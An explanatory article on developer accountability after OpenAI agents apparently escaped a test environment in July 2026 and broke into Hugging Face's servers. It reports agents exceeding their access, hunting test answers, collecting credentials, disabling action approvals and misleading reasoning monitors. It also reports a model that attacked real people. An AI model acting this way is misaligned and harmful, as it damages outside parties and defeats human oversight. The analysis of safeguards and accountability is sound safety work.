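# Developer accountability for an AI system's harmful actions

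## What a developer controls and what it means to hold it accountable

Developer accountability is the question of what an artificial intelligence (AI) company must answer for when a system it trained causes harm that nobody told it to cause. Any answer has to start from the company's decisions about how capable a system to run, which safeguards to switch on and what the system could access.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more heavily guarded version, and a research prototype for internal use. Each ran as an agent, a model connected to tools that can take many actions in a row without approval for each one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way out of a closed test environment and went looking for the test's answers at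 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were. On 19 July there was an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company announced the connection the next day.

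*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support assistant that looks up a shopper's past orders and gives advice based on them. The model is the trained program, which on its own can only produce text. The harness is the software that supplies the model's standing instructions, connects it to the order database and limits what it may do there. The model, harness and tools together make up the agent. If an online shop runs this assistant, the company that trained the model is the developer and the shop is the deployer. In the example, the database limits the number of requests it accepts, so the assistant sometimes cannot reach the order history and gives generic advice instead. A shopper who got bad advice would have to find out whether the training, the shop's instructions or the database connection caused it.

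In July OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It trained the models, supplied the harness and ran the test on its own machines. The outside researchers who maintain the test, ExploitGym, had no part in running it, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). No customer misused the product and no user typed a careless request, so the decisions were spread across fewer people than they would be in the shop.

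### Four meanings of "responsible"

In September 2026 a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. "Responsible" here can mean that the company caused the harm, deserves blame, owes compensation, or has to explain what happened and put it right. People easily confuse these meanings, and each requires different proof.

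Causing harm is the weakest ground for holding a developer accountable. OpenAI (2026) conceded in its first public statement, on 21 July, that a combination of its models had driven the incident. That concession does little to settle accountability, because most harms have several causes. The agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own dataset processor. Without those flaws this particular route would have been closed, yet few people would blame Hugging Face for the break-in on that basis.

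Blame also requires a bad intention or a lack of care. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part; his company had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence of hacking requires doing it knowingly. But a company that did not intend harm can still be to blame for carelessness, which is what California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges. He sued OpenAI in November, and in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* he calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.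 That may be true, and it would be evidence that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but it would not show that the industry's usual level of care was enough.

A company can also be careless and, by luck, cause no loss. From 9 July, agents tampered with OpenAI's own software store, putting a doctored file where a trusted one belonged, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. If carelessness let that happen, the company was just as careless as it would have been if the file had run everywhere, but it would have no loss to make good.

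Compensation is based on what the victim lost. The known loss to customers looks small beside the scale of the intrusion. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But the company also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it had not agreed to any of this. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A company could grant such a request without admitting fault, and some branches of law make a defendant pay however careful it was. Some payments are not compensation at all. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant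 and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and neither sum would be based on Hugging Face's losses. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of it.

A developer's duty to explain and correct is the one that cannot wait for a verdict. Delangue asked for details of the attack separately from the computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that within days other industry executives were pressing for the same details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. The technical report came out on 26 August, the same day as an outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from the research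 organisations METR and Redwood Research, had worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They say that, apart from marked exceptions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation is a real but short check on the company's story, and it covers the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, not all of the company's conduct.

California alleges that the public explanation remains incomplete. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control when the suit was filed but had told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure counts episodes during testing and does not mean 80 successful attacks.

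Hugging Face was also accountable to its users. It told them what the intruder had reached, closed the flaws, advised everyone to replace their access tokens and apologised for the disruption. It owed them all of this because it held their data, whether or not it was at fault for the break-in.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that people deserve blame for something only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excused what people do under compulsion or in ignorance, but not when they could have avoided the ignorance. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but he could have stayed sober. A company that could have looked for harmful behavior in its system but did not is in much the same position.

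Control is the difficult condition for accountability when the immediate actor is a machine. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Talk of "rogue" agents appeals largely because it equates control with directing each action, which would leave OpenAI with nothing to answer for. Accident investigators look further back than the last action. Ezell and colleagues adapt a scheme from aviation, which traces a crash from the pilot's unsafe act back through the conditions in the cockpit and the supervision of the crew to the habits of the organisation. For AI agents, they place the agent's own errors closest to the harm and trace those errors to its training and design and to its task, tools and information. A developer running its own test controls most of these. The scheme is meant to find causes and prevent repetition,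 so it helps investigators locate the relevant decisions but not judge which of them were wrong.

It is also hard to say what a company knows, because its staff do not all know the same things. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what that meant. It is fair to say that OpenAI had the information and failed to get it to the people who could act on it, and a company controls how information is passed among its staff.

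It also matters how specific the developer's knowledge was. Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that OpenAI knew of the general danger, but not that anyone there expected these agents to get out of this environment.

Applying the two conditions to a single decision means asking whether the company had another option, what it knew at the time, and whether the other option would have prevented or reduced the harm. These three questions arrange the old conditions for practical use and are not a test taken from a statute or a court. The first and third both concern control, because there is little ground for blaming a company for passing over an alternative that would have changed nothing.

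OpenAI could have monitored its models' reasoning during the July test. These models write out a train of thought before they act, and a monitor can read it and raise an alarm. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. It also knew that the task was to attack software, and it had itself lowered the safeguards. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that monitoring would have helped, because OpenAI has the most reason to play that down. But the estimate is for the system running in August, after the lessons of July, and an alarm prevents nothing unless somebody stops the run. Monitoring would probably have reduced the harm and might have prevented it.

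The words "at the time" matter in these questions because what a company learned afterwards cannot show what it ought to have done before. OpenAI published two accounts of the same events on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which acknowledges that there was an option. In the shorter summary, it used "should" instead of "could", which comes close to admitting fault. Both sentences rely on hindsight.

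### Five decisions on the way to release

The questions need decisions to work on. A developer makes five that matter most:

- Capability is the choice of how able a model to train, to run in tests and to release.
- Safety configuration settles which safeguards are on in a given run, among them the model's trained refusals, the filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors.
- Containment sets the technical limits on what a running system can reach, such as the internet or the company's other machines.
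- Through goal specification the developer lays down what the system is meant to achieve and by what means, in the rewards it uses in training and in the instructions it gives later.
- Once something has gone wrong or looks odd, the developer has to respond to the warning by stopping, carrying on or telling others.

A company trains a model, tests it internally, and may then release it. Goal specification begins in training, because the behavior rewarded there shapes what the model does later, and it continues with the instructions for each task. The capability decision comes up at every stage, because a company that has trained a powerful model can still decline to run it in a risky test or to release it. Staff can set safeguards and containment separately for each run, and the settings used inside a company may be looser than those for its customers. OpenAI acknowledges that its research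 work often goes without the protections it puts on its products. Warnings can appear at any stage.

An AI system can put outsiders at risk before its developer releases it. Some of OpenAI's critics have described the harm as following a release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, for example, says the company "released" an experimental model in July. By OpenAI's account, the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release, and only a small number of its staff used it. Systems can also reach outsiders during training. In a training run in May, an agent that needed a missing file tried to find it with a Hugging Face user's access token that was exposed on the internet.

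The stage before release can be more dangerous than the stage after it. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to learn the most a model can do, so that it can decide which safeguards the model will need. To measure this accurately, it removes some of the existing safeguards. The company therefore has the least protection in place while it is still finding out how much it needs, and safety depends on the test environment containing the model.

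People outside the company have no say at that stage. The shop in the earlier example chose its assistant, can read the terms of use and can switch it off. Hugging Face had no such choice about OpenAI's prototype. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not tell its users which model was behind it. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one that had none.

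## Capability: which model to build, run and release

A company that trains a large AI model chooses the model's size, data and training method, but it cannot choose the model's abilities directly and has to measure them. The results can change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag exercises, which are contests in breaking into practice systems. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

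Some developers have announced what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A capability threshold consists of a named ability, a test for it, and the response the developer promises if a model has that ability. Thresholds matter for accountability because outsiders can compare what the developer promised with what it did.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy that sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

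In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (fairly well-defended ones) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with tools to be able to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is for a model to be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

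OpenAI promises different things at each level, depending on what it wants to do with the model:

| Decision | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Train it further | Protect the model with strong security controls | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Run it inside the company | For large-scale use, add safeguards against misalignment | Have sufficient safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
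| Release it | Add safeguards against misuse | Have sufficient safeguards before release as well |

Misalignment here means a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who built it.

OpenAI's own staff write or choose the tests and run them, using the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better tools may later draw out more.

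OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews test scores and other evidence, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision. He can accept the remaining risk and can also act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may test a model when OpenAI thinks it worthwhile and feasible.

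OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the test and can waive the result. The framework is a weak limit on the company for that reason, but it is still good evidence of what OpenAI thought was dangerous and what it thought a careful company should do.

The framework is also meant to prevent much larger disasters than the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could follow such a policy and still have no rule meant to prevent a break-in at one other company.

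### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, this meant Anthropic had to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

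Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

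Anthropic replaced its old promise with a narrower one. It will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else with a model able to automate AI research, and it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is under control. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good protections and its own are worse. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

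The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much.

Anthropic's argument is strongest where the danger comes from users. Someone who cannot get help with a weapon from a careful company may get it from a careless one. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company's own laboratory. If OpenAI had not run its July test, no competitor would have broken into Hugging Face in its place. The same objection applies to a similar provision in OpenAI's framework, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

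Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattack. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns the automation of research. The fourth, for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", is the closest match to OpenAI's cyber levels. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It must also be plausible that these systems could commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Breaking into a company to find the answers to a test would probably not qualify.

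Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was in force by July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, they also need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. In that case, the check on the chief executive is stronger than OpenAI's.

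### Did the thresholds bind the July prototype?

Training a model, running it internally and releasing it expose different people to risk. A release adds users with their own purposes, and most of what OpenAI promises at the High capability level concerns those users. But OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July, so the safeguards it promises before a release did not apply.

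The framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a substantial advance on what came before. The prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well have qualified. It is less clear whether running a model in a test counts as deploying it.

A rule that depends on a test result also cannot protect anyone during the test, so the company has to use what it knows about earlier models to decide how careful to be. OpenAI knew a good deal, since it had said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February it had begun treating a released model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High.

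A High capability rating should have required safeguards against misalignment, at least for large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, recalls that critics had already accused OpenAI in February of omitting them for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

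The framework's entry on cybersecurity favours the critics. It requires the safeguards at High without making autonomy a condition, and mentions autonomy only when describing the risk. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI rely on a model's lack of autonomy, and gives test results as an example of evidence for it. In any case, that argument would not work for the July agents, which operated on their own for days. OpenAI could still argue that the prototype was not in large-scale use, because only a few staff had access to it. But a few people can start many agents, and the framework does not define "large-scale".

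Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. He noted that the model had spent a weekend trying different routes into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

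OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not name the prototype. But in September it called a later model the first that it was designating Critical, which implies that it had never given the prototype that rating.

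The July events do not prove that OpenAI was wrong. To meet the definition through zero-day exploits, a model has to find them at all levels of severity and in many critical systems. Johnson himself said that the wording was open to dispute and that it was unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face would meet the severity requirement. The critics have a better case under the wording about novel attacks, because the agents planned and carried out a long intrusion when their task was only to solve a set of exercises. It is still debatable whether their strategy was "novel" and Hugging Face was "hardened", since OpenAI does not define either word in the framework.

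OpenAI has a more cautious standard that would have avoided this argument. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, the company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for the prototype after July. Unless it had test results that did so, it should have applied to the prototype the standard it was about to apply to its next model.

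### Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but allowed other work to continue.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still holding back its largest planned training run. The same day, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

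The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

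In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to release the model soon but to restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities, first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on defence.

OpenAI did slow down, which delayed its work and cost it money. But it had promised to halt development at Critical only until it had specified the necessary safeguards. By the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it could say that those safeguards existed, and it had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. The promise therefore never required it to halt. A promise that takes effect on formal designation is weak when the company chooses the designation date. It would be stronger if it took effect once the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI would then have had to halt all development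 of Astra on 7 August, when it halted only part of it.

The simpler first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place. Under either version, the company can continue if its safeguards are good enough, so how the company shows that they are matters a great deal.

OpenAI's published evidence about Astra came from the company's own tests. One set tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other safeguards to catch the rest. Another test imitated the conditions of July and tempted the models to attack the systems around them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the test was a simulation, and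 the July agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI believed was closed.

### Which laws reach these decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their voluntary policies whenever they like, but legislators have made parts of the practice compulsory. GovAI says the laws in California, New York and the European Union built on companies' frameworks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state. The framework must address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary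 of its assessment of these internal-use risks.

The threshold for catastrophic harm is still high. OpenAI's summary defines it as contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The July intrusion did not reach that threshold, but the duty is to manage the risk beforehand, and a model that can break into one technology company without being told to might do much more damage somewhere else.

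OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, to comply with SB 53, rather than the Preparedness Framework. The new framework's top cyber level is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but it includes no promise to halt development. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve further development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. So the best-known promises are in documents that SB 53 does not directly enforce. They still have some legal weight, because the law forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

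OpenAI also seems to read the duty on internal use narrowly. Its legal framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones, for risks from getting around oversight. But in the statute, those risks are one example of what a framework must cover. Agents that escape a test environment seem clearly covered on either reading.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in July. Legislators based its final text largely on California's, and it should apply to internal use in much the same way.

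The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how they can comply, and companies that sign it promise to maintain a safety framework and report on their models to the EU's AI Office. But the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the prototype, which did most of the damage, was not, and nobody planned to sell it. The prototype therefore probably fell outside the Act, and California's law comes closest to covering it.

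### Does knowing more mean owing more?

A company that has measured a dangerous ability should take more care than one with no reason to suspect it. Most people accept this in other fields. A chemist who knows a compound explodes when warm has to store it more carefully than one who had good reason to think it harmless. Negligence law also takes account of what a defendant knew. On this view, OpenAI's own ratings count against it, because it had known since February that its models could be High in cybersecurity and it ran a stronger one in July.

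One objection is that this gives companies a reason not to test. Each test adds to the company's obligations and leaves a record that a plaintiff can use, while a competitor that ran no tests can claim it didn't know about the risks. The public would then know less about the most dangerous models.

Ignorance is an excuse only for someone who had no reason to look, so the objection is not decisive. After one company's scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months, no developer of a similar model could reasonably have assumed that its own was harmless. Failing to test after that would be careless in itself, and might also be illegal where the law requires the company to assess risks.

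A rule could also require a company to treat a new model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise, so that testing could only reduce the company's obligations. OpenAI did something close to this when it tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure of the model's abilities.

Even if models counted as dangerous until tests cleared them, a company would have reason to use weak tests, since these can make a capable model look safe. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to decide which tests were good enough. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI said in February that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, and treated this as a reason not to add the extra safeguards. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to show that the model lacked this ability or add the safeguards.

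## Safety configuration: which safeguards are switched on

A capability rating describes what a model can do with few safeguards switched on, but customers rarely use a model in that state. In July, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in one safety configuration and running it on ExploitGym in another.

### What each safeguard does

The earliest safeguard is built in during training, when the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for working malware. These refusals stop people who ask plainly, but others find wordings that get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. But this was getting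 harder, as finding a general method took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one.

Users can't switch off a trained refusal, but the developer can, by keeping a second version of the model that refuses less. The developer can also make a model more cautious. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra so that the company can increase the model's caution with users it has flagged as high-risk.

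Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Some of OpenAI's classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests before the model receives them, and others check what it produces. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. All these classifiers have trouble telling attackers from defenders, because both ask about attacks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the guardrails on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion, and the company turned to GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model. The developer controls the classifiers and can switch them off for its own staff or trusted testers.

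The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. A system prompt can make bad behavior less likely but cannot block it. Whoever builds the harness writes the system prompt, so OpenAI writes it for Codex, customers for their own products, and testers for their tests.

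Codex has an action-review mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines any step that needs elevated permissions before the agent takes it, and either blocks the step or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, but they can leave it off. Sometimes the agent can remove an approval step itself. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and in one of them Astra disabled the approval of each action and then set up an automation. Such cases were rare. OpenAI's reviewers or tools raised 34 serious flags for Astra in the whole exercise and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

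Monitoring is the last safeguard, because it detects behavior that has already begun. The developer decides which runs it covers. Under rules that OpenAI introduced after July, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had attacked real people during an AISI test. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor looking for a stated intention to hurt someone could miss such a case. OpenAI also wrote in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its results show the importance of developing checks beyond reading the reasoning.

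### Why testers switch safeguards off

ExploitGym measures whether a model can find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. If the classifiers were on, they would block the model on much of the test, and it would score badly however capable it was. A company that relied on that score would release the model with too little protection. People also keep finding ways past safeguards, so the company needs to know what an attacker could do with the model after getting past them.

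In December 2026, AISI showed what such a test can reveal, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with serious defences and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If the models' safeguards had been on, all three might have failed, and AISI would not have learned how they differed.

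A score obtained this way can still overstate or understate the danger. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also thought the models could get better results with improved tools, a larger budget or a human guide.

The case for switching safeguards off during a capability test covers only those that would lower the score. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it worked on two separate dangers, abuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model. Refusals and classifiers deal mostly with abuse, and a capability test has to remove them because the tester is asking for what they exist to prevent. The system prompt, action review and monitoring of reasoning deal largely with unauthorised actions. They can stay on,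 because a tester can measure how well a model attacks the assigned program without leaving it free to attack another company.

The division is not exact. An instruction to be careful might make a model give up early, and a reviewer that did not understand the exercise might block legitimate steps, either of which would lower the score. But a developer can measure the effect by running a sample of tasks with and without these safeguards, which takes little effort compared with the full test.

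### Which safeguards did the July test need off?

A tester who removes a safeguard should replace it with something that covers the same danger. OpenAI broadly accepts this, writing that it needs strongly isolated environments to do its research safely. AISI (2026) is stricter and says a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

In July, OpenAI mainly used one kind of barrier, network isolation, in place of several safeguards. The models behind it were being tested on how well they could break through barriers. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

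| Safeguard | State in July | Would it have lowered the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Probably weakened; OpenAI says only that GPT-5.6 Sol had "reduced safeguards" | Yes, whenever the model declined a task |
| Classifiers | Off | Yes, by blocking the assigned work |
| Product system prompt | Absent; OpenAI tests research models with shorter, generic prompts | Possibly |
| Action review | Absent | Possibly, depending on what the reviewer could block |
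| Monitoring of reasoning | Absent | No, as long as it only raised alarms |

Monitoring is the clearest case of a safeguard that was missing for reasons unrelated to the test. A monitor that follows a run and alerts someone doesn't affect the score, and stopping a bad run loses only that run's result. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on staff using models to write code. That explanation concerns the company's priorities, and nobody there has argued that monitoring would have distorted the measurement.

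The system prompt and action review are harder to judge. A developer may want a short, uniform prompt so that it can compare research models. It could still have given every model the same additional sentence limiting the agents to their assigned targets. A reviewer could have allowed any attack on the assigned program and blocked steps directed at anything else. OpenAI's later experiments provide some evidence on whether either change would have affected the scores.

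### OpenAI's tests after the intrusion

OpenAI reviewed the July test to see what its product safeguards would have done, and reported that its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk output on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is true but not very informative, because ExploitGym's tasks require dangerous output. A filter that blocked the assigned work would have ended the test, and flagging that work does not show that the filter could have distinguished the break-in at Hugging Face from the exercise.

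The experiment with the harness and system prompt is more useful because the agents could carry on with their task. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its target during ExploitGym. It compared the short prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. The product versions could reduce the rate of these attempts to less than 1% of the rate with the short prompts.

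OpenAI gives that figure for the Codex harness, but elsewhere in the same technical report it describes a drop of "over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness. The two figures are consistent, since a hundredfold drop leaves 1%. OpenAI may have run one experiment and named the harness differently each time, or run two experiments with similar results. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would need to know which, because ChatGPT and Codex are different products.

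The result is also incomplete, because OpenAI gives the size of the drop but not the starting rate. Suppose the starting rate was near 56%, which is how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked surrounding systems when OpenAI later imitated the July conditions. A drop to less than 1% of that rate would still allow up to five attempts in one pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and in July the agents shared what they found with one another. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the models became worse at the assigned task. If they did not, OpenAI could have had nearly the whole benefit without affecting the measurement, and leaving out the product prompt would be hard to defend.

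OpenAI ran its action reviewer on a selection of the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But the records cannot show what the agents would have done after a step was blocked. They might have stopped, but they were unusually persistent and might instead have looked for a way that the reviewer did not recognise as dangerous. An unattended test also has no user to confirm a doubtful step, so the reviewer would have had to block it outright. OpenAI does not say how many legitimate steps the reviewer would have flagged, which matters in a test made up of attacks.

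The fourth finding is OpenAI's estimate that its August monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. By August the company had studied these events to improve how it recognised this kind of behavior, so it was partly testing the monitor on what it had learned from. The estimate is good evidence that the July behavior was visible in the models' reasoning and actions, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch something new.

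OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and it calls the harness and review experiments preliminary. It has a commercial reason to publish the results, since they suggest that customers are safer than Hugging Face was. The results are also awkward for OpenAI because they suggest that it already had safeguards that might have prevented the intrusion but did not use them on the test.

### What AISI's runs show about the switch

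AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident from the same month. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times between two simulated networks, using seven models. It switched off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

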